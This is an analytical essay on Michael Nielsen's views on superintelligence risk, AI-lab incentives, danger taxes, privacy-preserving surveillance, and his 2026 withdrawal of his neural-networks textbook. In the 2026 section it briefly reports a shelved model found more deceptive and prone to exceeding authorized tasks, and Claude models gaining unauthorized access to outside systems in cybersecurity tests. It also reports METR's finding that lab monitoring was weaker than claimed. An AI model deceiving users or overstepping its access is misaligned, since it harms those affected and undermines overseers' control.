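People who work on AI safety often discuss timelines, prediction markets and the probability of doom. Nielsen puts imagination before forecasting, because forecasters treat ASI as something that will happen to people, when people are deciding whether and when to build it. There would also be nothing to forecast if Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good hadn't imagined thinking machines.

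Nielsen therefore spends the middle of the essay describing good futures, with new kinds of mind and experience, programmable matter, and an end to hunger and aging. To show how much room there is for growth, he notes that the sun puts out more than ten trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. He admits that the sketch is impressionistic and includes little about new forms of meaning or social organization.

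Nielsen calls an imagined future object, or class of objects, a "hyper-entity". Examples include a city on Mars, a space elevator, world government and artificial superintelligence. Lasers and contraceptive pills were hyper-entities until people made them. A genetically engineered dragon is a hyper-entity, but an ordinary dragon isn't, because nobody thinks of it as a future object. Nielsen got the idea partly from parties in San Francisco, where he met hundreds of people who had organized their lives around artificial general intelligence, which did not exist.

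The concept of a hyper-entity helps explain how an imaginary object can attract money and talent before anyone knows how to build it. It also weakens the claim that ASI is inevitable, since shared beliefs can change. Nielsen thinks AGI would be considerably delayed if it became as unpopular as the Vietnam War was in its later stages. He wants people to design better hyper-entities, including safer ones, and suggests a journal or prize for "vision papers" like Turing's on machine intelligence, in which a scientist describes a possibility without yet having data or hard results. He argues that science fiction is a less reliable source because its writers look for what makes a good story, and a faster-than-light drive is easy to write about whether or not it can exist.

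However, a vision of safety might not attract people as AGI has, because AGI could be enormously profitable for whoever builds it, while most of the safety Nielsen wants offers its makers little profit. His belief that people who imagine only bad futures will probably get one also fits poorly with his own examples. Visions of good futures do give people something to build, but "the ozone hole" and "nuclear war" were frightening ideas, and he credits them with helping people to coordinate. These warnings led to treaties, and he even writes that humanity responds better the worse the threat it anticipates.

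### Safety improvised in time

Nielsen bases much of his hope on history. No one knows in detail how to make ASI safe, but people have seldom known such things in advance. At about 14 he read *The Cold and the Dark*, a book about the aftermath of nuclear war, and came to think one was likely. His teachers told him that he would probably die from nuclear war, acid rain, the ozone hole or a similar disaster. In his twenties he realized that many of the predictions hadn't come true. He now sees "hubris" in much pessimism, because people assume that a problem has no solution if they don't know of one, even though a stranger may already have a good approach.

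Nielsen ends with a story from the physicist Richard Feynman. After helping to build the atomic bomb, Feynman saw people constructing a bridge in New York and thought they were crazy, because he believed everything would soon be destroyed. Almost forty years later, he was glad they had gone ahead.

The point about hubris is logically sound, but it shows only that one person's ignorance of a solution is weak evidence that none exists. It gives no reason to think there is one. A dominant recipe for ruin would by definition have no defense, so the pessimist would be right about defenses and only prevention would remain. The historical examples are also mixed. Nielsen says that the response to climate change and nuclear weapons is still insufficient, and that he only partly understands why acid rain faded, which makes it hard to know whether the same causes would help again.

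Only a species that has survived can look back on its history, so we can also infer little from the absence of past extinctions about how close they came. Even for disasters that would leave witnesses, a few decades without one are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Suppose the chance of a full-scale nuclear war were 1% a year. The chance of avoiding one for the 79 years from the first atomic test to Nielsen's essay would be 0.99^79, or about 45%. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, it would be about 92%. The absence of such a war therefore favors the lower yearly chance over the higher one by only about two to one. Nielsen makes a similar point in a footnote, where he tells admirers of nuclear weapons that 79 years is not an impressive time for a species to survive.

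He can partly answer this objection, because historians can trace the causes of some successes. The rescue of the ozone layer, for example, looks more like competence than luck. Still, the people involved had time to discover a mistake and survive it. In his 2026 talk, Nielsen describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people. The error was terrible for them, but the damage was local, and others could learn from it.

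Past threats also came more slowly than those Nielsen expects from ASI. He answers that AGI, and eventually ASI, will help to supply safety too. Machines might design a defense quickly, but putting it in place could still take people much longer, as it did with fire alarms. People would also be relying on machines whose own safety is in doubt. In the passage Nielsen quotes, von Neumann trusted in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", but he also blamed the crisis on the speed of progress. The record of improvised safety is a good reason to keep trying, though it can't show that trying will be enough.

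### How strong a thesis is this?

In *Techno-Optimism*, John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. Defending it requires an account of the facts, a set of values, a judgment that good prevails by those values, and a reason to credit technology. In the strongest version, good will certainly prevail by a wide margin, and technology is enough to ensure it. In the weakest, good may prevail by a small margin, and technology is important but not decisive.

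Andreessen is near the strong end of optimism, since he believes that more technology can solve any material problem. Nielsen is hard to place on a single scale, but Danaher's account allows a mix of strong and weak elements. Although Nielsen hopes for an extremely good future, he claims only that it is possible and that reaching it will depend heavily on institutions and norms.

Danaher considers strong techno-optimism indefensible, because nobody can predict technology far ahead, but he defends a modest version based on human agency. He argues that good may prevail, that whether it does depends partly on what people do together, and that believing this makes them more likely to act. Some of his evidence comes from studies of patients with HIV and breast cancer, in which those with positive beliefs about their own agency tended to do better. These findings add to Nielsen's cancer example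 by suggesting that optimism may help a patient who accepts the diagnosis and gets treatment. But they are weak evidence about the survival of a species, and confidence can also encourage people to build dangerous technology.

Read this way, wise optimism is defensible because it is a modest position. It doesn't favor coceleration over a halt. Someone who campaigns for a treaty against ASI can meet the definition by acknowledging the risk, understanding it and acting in the hope of success. Nielsen describes decelerationists as pessimistic about everything except stopping, yet he counts the treaty that phased out CFCs among humanity's greatest achievements. To choose between coceleration and a halt, people need to know what coceleration would involve in practice. Nielsen examines two proposals, one to change market incentives and the other to watch for danger directly.

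### A tax on danger

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, makes buyers and sellers pay for the harm their transactions do to others. The tax should equal the marginal social harm, which is the damage that one more unit does to people outside the sale. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage, a company pays $50 to emit it, and so emits it only when doing so is worth more than $50 to the company. The tax gives the company a reason to stop producing at the point that is best for society, where the benefit of one more unit equals its private cost plus its social harm.

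Someone has to estimate the harm in dollars, which is difficult even for carbon. Nielsen reports that the Obama administration estimated the damage at roughly $50 a ton, the first Trump administration at less than $10 and the Biden administration at more than $200. He finds the fourfold gap between the two Democratic administrations' estimates even more striking than the gap between the parties.

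Nielsen gives no figures for AI, though he writes that the right tax on an ASI able to wipe out humanity would be essentially unbounded. As a rough illustration, valuing each life at $10 million puts the loss of 8 billion people at $80 quadrillion, without counting anyone who might have been born later. The tax would then be $80 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of that loss and $80 trillion for a one-in-a-thousand chance. A very rich company might be able to pay the first, but no company could pay the second, which would amount to a ban. Accelerationists and decelerationists disagree about the probability by more than a factor of a thousand, and they would have to settle that before they could agree on a rate.

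Officials would also have to set the tax rate while many of a system's dangers were still hidden. The tax would charge harmless users for what malicious ones do, though Nielsen replies that harmless users bear some responsibility because their money pays for later, more dangerous systems. With free open models, there may be no sale to tax, so governments would probably have to tax training instead.

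Nielsen suggests starting with narrow taxes, for example on misinformation or security vulnerabilities, and learning from them. This is sensible because officials can measure some of those harms, but a tax on security vulnerabilities would teach them little about what price to put on extinction. Such taxes may also be unpopular. Nielsen quotes Buterin's account of a fund for public goods, where Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's grant as well as to increase it. Many people hated the idea, and Buterin concluded that communities find it much harder to punish harm collectively than to reward good work.

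### Surveillance that preserves freedom

The more direct approach is to watch for people preparing a catastrophe and stop them. The urban theorist Jane Jacobs argued that "eyes on the street" make cities safer, and fire alarms and nuclear inspectors work on the same principle. But surveillance gives the watchers power over the people they watch. Nielsen asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible, meaning surveillance and policing that prevent catastrophic threats while respecting or strengthening liberal values. It would extend old protections, such as search warrants and the separation of powers, by adding cryptography and institutions that have reasons to check one another.

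Nielsen's main example is DNA synthesis. Customers send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it back. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who do roughly 80% of this work, compare orders with a database of regulated pathogens and check who their customers are. They refuse suspicious orders and report them to the police. When Nielsen wrote in 2024, these standards were voluntary, and he considered them relatively weak. That year the White House drew up a framework to require federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

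Screening also creates risks. Consortium members keep records of orders for at least eight years and aren't required to encrypt or ever delete them, so someone who stole the records could learn what many laboratories are planning. Lists of dangerous pathogens can guide attackers. Experts can also become attackers. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, an army biodefense researcher who had helped with the investigation.

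Nielsen describes three cryptographic remedies, some of which the SecureDNA collaboration has built into a prototype. Customers would encrypt sequences before sending them for screening, so that the screeners never learn what a laboratory is making. The list of dangerous sequences would stay secret, even while trusted experts update it. Finally, companies would keep encrypted records that they can't routinely read. If a new pandemic agent appeared, investigators could check it against the records. An independent authority could release a key to identify whoever ordered it, much as a judge issues a search warrant.

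Encrypting the records of DNA orders is an improvement on keeping readable files, but the example is less informative about ASI. Screening works because most DNA orders pass through a limited number of companies. A recipe for ruin that needed only household materials would have no such checkpoint, and preventing its use might mean watching everyone. The encrypted records also help mainly after an attack, by identifying the culprit. That could deter someone who fears prison, but not a doomsday cult, and it would come too late against a weapon that kills everyone. Watchers must also recognize what they see. Nielsen points out that a 19th-century general shown the Manhattan Project would have had no idea why anyone was refining so much uranium.

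Many people tell Nielsen that pervasive surveillance always ends in tyranny. He answers that their objection can't apply to provably beneficial surveillance, which is by definition compatible with liberal values. His answer follows from the definition alone, so it doesn't show that such a system could exist or that it would stay beneficial under a new government. Buterin fears, more specifically, that a tiny elite could control a whole country without many people's cooperation, because modern surveillance can collect the information and AI can interpret it. Cryptography can limit what officials read, but as Nielsen concedes, someone with a gun can force others to hand over their keys.

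Nielsen expects any lasting solution to need more surveillance, but he thinks that with today's ideas about government, this surveillance could be as bad as the threat it was meant to prevent. He writes that without privacy there would have been no Galileo, Rachel Carson or Martin Luther King, and that people who lived under the East German Stasi stopped experimenting even in thought. He calls provably beneficial surveillance "an idea of last resort" and says the part about surveillance was the most unpleasant part of the essay to write.

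## What a researcher should do, and what Nielsen did next

Nielsen ends the essay by asking what he should do. He compares humanity to a motorcyclist who sees a chasm ahead. Braking is the obvious response, but a rider who is close to the edge and going fast enough may do better to try to jump across. Braking leads to what Nielsen calls the precautionary world, and jumping leads to the posthuman world.

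In the posthuman world, people keep building more capable technology and increasing the supply of safety to match. They gradually hand much of their power to AGIs and then to ASIs, and posthuman beings take over supplying safety. Nielsen calls this path dangerous. It requires institutions that can produce far more non-market safety than today's, and do so again each time a new technology raises the problem again.

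In the precautionary world, people slow down radically. They limit ASI, synthetic biology, nuclear weapons and any destabilizing technology that comes later, while keeping as much freedom, abundance and creativity as they can. Nielsen expects many people who want to stop ASI but welcome all other technology to end up favoring this world, because an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could still cause a catastrophe even if ASI doesn't.

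Nielsen says little more about this precautionary world and calls the omission "a significant shortcoming" of the essay. He expects useful ideas to come from followers of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. He also leaves open whether a precautionary world would stagnate and then fall into ruin anyway. He spends a whole part of the essay imagining posthuman futures, so readers can't fairly compare them with a precautionary world.

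Nielsen answers the common dismissal that China would never slow down. He points out that China banned leaded gasoline out of self-interest, without any threat from the United States, and that it has a similar reason to be careful with ASI. The comparison is limited, because a country that gives up leaded gasoline doesn't give its rivals a military advantage.

Nielsen doesn't choose between the worlds. He thinks both are seriously dangerous and that many of the best short-term actions are the same in either. His planned projects include studies of beneficial surveillance, taxes on dangerous AI and the governance of AI companies, along with a prize for visions of good futures. A society would need this work whether it builds ASI or restrains it. But the two worlds call for different answers on whether to help build ASI, and putting off that decision is risky because the danger gets closer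 in the meantime.

### The advice and the litmus test

Nielsen advises researchers to work on non-market safety and on differential technological development, especially on ways to get civilization to practice it. He leaves the details open. Some people might work on climate, biosafety or nuclear safety. Others might design new "amplifiers", his word for institutions that determine what a society gets more of, as markets do with things people want to buy. He thinks expertise in climate or AI ethics is at least as valuable for addressing the risks of ASI as expertise in technical alignment. Whether he is right depends on how much experience with one danger helps with another. Knowing how to negotiate a treaty might help, but knowledge of the atmosphere won't help anyone inspect an AI model.

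In his 2026 talk, Nielsen gave two speculative examples of such work in biology. Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs the company Red Queen Bio, has suggested wearable devices that detect pathogens and adjust the wearer's immune system in real time. Nielsen also credits Carl Shulman with the observation that a laboratory secure enough for dangerous airborne microbes costs only a small multiple of ordinary San Francisco real estate. Both cost very roughly $1,000 a square foot, so a rich society could afford to make its buildings much safer if biological disasters became common.

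The essay's most specific advice is that researchers should avoid working at AGI organizations unless these are making major sacrifices for non-market safety. Nielsen had been tempted to do such work himself. He reasoned that if machines will one day supply most of the world's safety, perhaps he had a duty to help build them well. He "desperately wanted" to reach that conclusion and briefly half-convinced himself. He decided against it because he considers it self-evident that people shouldn't work on technologies that plausibly will be used for indiscriminate killing. Taken literally, this rule excludes much more than AI, possibly including the biology he hopes will protect people, because he holds that any deep understanding of nature can serve good and bad ends.

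Nielsen wanted a litmus test to tell serious companies from those engaged in "safety theater". His test was whether a company was willing to make genuine and sufficient sacrifices for non-market safety now, including sometimes giving up growth. Promises about the future didn't count. In 2024 he wasn't optimistic that any leading company would pass. He judged that OpenAI had kept none of its commitments to be open, not-for-profit and governed by a board that put humanity above profit, and that Anthropic hadn't kept its commitment to concentrate on research instead of products that drive the market.

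The test is demanding because the company has to give something up, and the action has to protect against harms that customers wouldn't punish the company for. But how much the company must give up is unclear, so it could make several real sacrifices and still not know whether they were enough.

### Applying the test in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its rules for developing more powerful models. In 2023 the policy included a pledge to pause if the company couldn't guarantee safety, which Anthropic dropped in 2026. According to Winer (2026), in *Michael Nielsen takes down his free AI textbook after 13 years*, the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that commitments by a single company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A pause would have been the kind of sacrifice Nielsen's test calls for, so dropping the pledge counts against Anthropic. Kaplan's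 defense may still be right, since a pause by one developer could give the lead to less careful ones. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, so if the argument is sound now, the pledge was never worth much.

OpenAI can point to a more tangible sacrifice. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI (2026) says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

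Giving up a major launch in the middle of a race is best seen as a real but modest sacrifice, made partly for safety that the market already rewards. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as an unsafe one, so commercial interest alone might explain the decision. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But customers might not notice subtle deception for years, and Nielsen expects companies to neglect such slow, hidden harms.

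The third case is *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which the evaluation group METR published in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and only secondarily because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

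Submitting to this kind of criticism slightly hurts a company's reputation, and few customers demand it, so it counts as a small sacrifice for non-market safety. METR's findings reflect less well on Anthropic than the company's willingness to be reviewed does. If the risk is low because the models are weak, it will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too.

Anthropic has also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company said a setup error had connected the test environments to the internet. Winer reports that Nielsen cites these incidents as evidence against the labs. They do show carelessness, but the public knows about them partly because Anthropic published them. Counting such disclosures only against a company would reward its more secretive competitors.

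### Asking for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines, with whom Nielsen shared a house in 2018. Schulman added that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

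Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" because AI had begun to speed up its own development. According to a Guardian report summarized in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), he repeated the call at a San Francisco conference, where the head of the chipmaker Nvidia argued for running "as fast as you can".

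rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, finds these appeals worthless. The post, on the forum LessWrong, points out that the heads of the same companies signed a warning about extinction in 2023 and then accelerated. They released stronger models soon after the latest appeals too. The author concludes that people should ignore whatever the labs say about risk.

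That conclusion is too strong. A company can ask for a limit on everyone and refuse to stop alone without contradicting itself, as a fishing crew might ask for a quota and keep fishing until it gets one. But a company gives up little by asking, and Nielsen's test counts only what it gives up. Anthropic's commitment to independent evaluators is more useful evidence because outsiders can check whether the company keeps it and what it does when the evaluators object.

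### *Which Future?*

In *Which Future?*, a talk he gave in January 2026 and published in February, Nielsen still called himself an optimist. He admitted that nobody has a convincing program for making ASI safe, but he wanted people to develop ideas anyway. He argued that if AI causes major disasters in the next decade or two, governments may suddenly consider measures that now look unrealistic, and the ideas need to be ready by then.

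Nielsen had "little confidence" in the paths that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking, yet he was unsure about his own decision to stay out. He said that working on ASI would be fun and lucrative, and might be the only way to help create a good future. He also worried that people inside the labs might be losing the ability to learn from outsiders. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, described something similar in officials with access to secrets, who eventually stop learning from anyone without it.

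Nielsen ended the talk with two physicists he admires. Joseph Rotblat was the only physicist to leave the Manhattan Project after it became clear that the Nazis were no longer pursuing a bomb. He knew that leaving wouldn't stop the Allies from building theirs. Later he helped found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear safety, which helped make nuclear treaties possible. John Wheeler, whose brother was killed in Italy in 1944, regretted only that the bomb hadn't come sooner, and went on to work on the hydrogen bomb. Nielsen believes Rotblat was right, though he isn't completely certain.

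### The withdrawal of the textbook

On November 27, 2026, Nielsen replaced *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* with a signed note and removed its code from GitHub. He wrote that he didn't want to help, "even in a very small way", to train people for work at the frontier labs, which he accused of "knowingly endangering all of humanity". The note does not mention copyright or companies' use of books as training data.

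When he wrote the book, Nielsen expected AGI to be many decades away. He thought it would bring challenges, but people would probably deal with them as the technology developed. In a footnote that Winer quotes, he says he underestimated the money that would go into AI by a factor of perhaps 1,000, and that this brought powerful AI forward by perhaps 15 to 20 years. These figures are consistent if the price of computing halves every 18 months to two years, since it then takes about ten halvings, or 15 to 20 years, to fall a thousandfold. Someone who spends 1,000 times as much can buy the same computing power that much earlier.

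Nielsen's advice hasn't changed much since 2024, when he was already telling people to avoid labs that made no major sacrifices. In the 2024 essay he called steps like the one in the note "short-sighted and reflexive" because they weren't based on a deep investigation of the problem. Two years and several long essays later, that objection no longer applies.

But Nielsen has become much more certain. In the essay he hoped he was wrong about the companies, and in January 2026 he still had doubts. By November he was sure no frontier lab would come close to passing a fair test, and he told readers to treat any promise from Anthropic about the future as theater.

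Wise optimism, as Nielsen defines it, allows someone to expect disaster while working to prevent it, so taking down the book is compatible with it. He has applied the idea to a world in which the money arrived sooner and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. But taking down the book adds nothing to the supply of safety. It follows his advice not to help the labs, while the harder part of his advice, building non-market safety, still depends on his other work.

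### The arithmetic of joining a lab

The note criticizes a common justification for working at an AI lab. Suppose someone believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people. Building it would then seem to contribute to 800 million expected deaths. But suppose they also believe that somebody will build it regardless. If a more careful developer can lower the risk to 9%, joining that developer saves 80 million lives in expectation.

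Nielsen calls this argument "horrific" but grants it "a certain surface plausibility". He replies that everything depends on whether the person really reduces the risk. Good intentions don't show this, and neither does working on technical alignment, which he thinks makes the products more attractive and speeds up the race. If faster progress leaves society less time to prepare, it adds risk that has to be set against the reduction:

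| Risk added by speeding up the race | Resulting risk | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 80 million fewer |
| 0.5 percentage points | 9.5% | 40 million fewer |
| 1 percentage point | 10% | No change |
| 2 percentage points | 11% | 80 million more |

A percentage point is also a lot to attribute to one person. If a company of 5,000 people lowered the risk by that much, the average employee's share would be 16,000 lives saved. That would be an extraordinary achievement for a career, but if the company raised the risk by the same amount, the average employee would share responsibility for as many deaths. The direction of the effect therefore matters more than its size, and nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell 9% from 11%.

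Nielsen deals with this uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on the labs. He asks whether an independent jury representing humanity would believe that the people working on frontier AI are reducing the risk, and answers no for all or almost all of them. He accepts that wingsuit jumpers may risk their own lives, but the labs are risking everyone's. This is a good reason to demand evidence from the labs, but it doesn't show that staying out is safer, because the risk could rise if careful people leave and careless ones replace them.

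The labs' reply centers on that possibility. Amodei has written that if a company declines to build powerful AI, its rivals will get there "nearly as fast". He has also argued that holding back could leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic's founding rationale is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

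To say "nearly" is to concede that each company speeds things up a little. Every company can also give the same reply, pointing to the others as proof that the race will continue without it, even though the race consists of these companies. If most of them stopped, the premise that somebody will build ASI soon would be much weaker, which is why the proposals for coordinated pacing matter so much to this argument.

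The calculation leaves out other effects of joining. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) warns that as labs draw professors and students away from universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. A new employee could contribute to that loss even without speeding up research. On the other hand, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, expects Anthropic's public share offering to release a huge amount of money for charity, some of which could pay for safety work that the market neglects. nescio13 asks whether receiving that money is a bit like winning a hand of whist on the Titanic.

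### Responses to the withdrawal

Within a day, a discussion of the withdrawal on the technology forum Hacker News had passed 500 points and 300 comments. The blogger nescio13 mostly supports Nielsen, and agrees that the labs are leaving the rest of humanity no time to learn how to defend itself. nescio13 especially criticizes people who treat governance as someone else's job, because work that everyone leaves to others will probably never get done. But in the same post, nescio13 also describes the withdrawal as "a bit late in the day".

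Withdrawing a book that so many people already have is also hard. According to Winer, the day after Nielsen emptied the code repository, GitHub showed 7,118 copies made by other users. The Internet Archive has been saving the site since November 2013, and the book's license lets anyone share it for noncommercial purposes if they give credit. A determined student can still find the book, and the labs are unlikely to run short of recruits even without it.

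Removing the book might even harm safety slightly, because people outside the labs also learned from it, and some of them may be the inspectors and independent researchers whom Frazier fears society will lack. Any larger effect will probably come from the note that replaced the book. Rotblat's resignation didn't delay the atomic bomb either, and Nielsen admires him largely for what he did afterward.

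The withdrawal drew far more attention than the argument behind it. The 2024 essay received few published responses, and the most detailed objections to Nielsen's views on alignment came from readers of his shorter 2025 talk.
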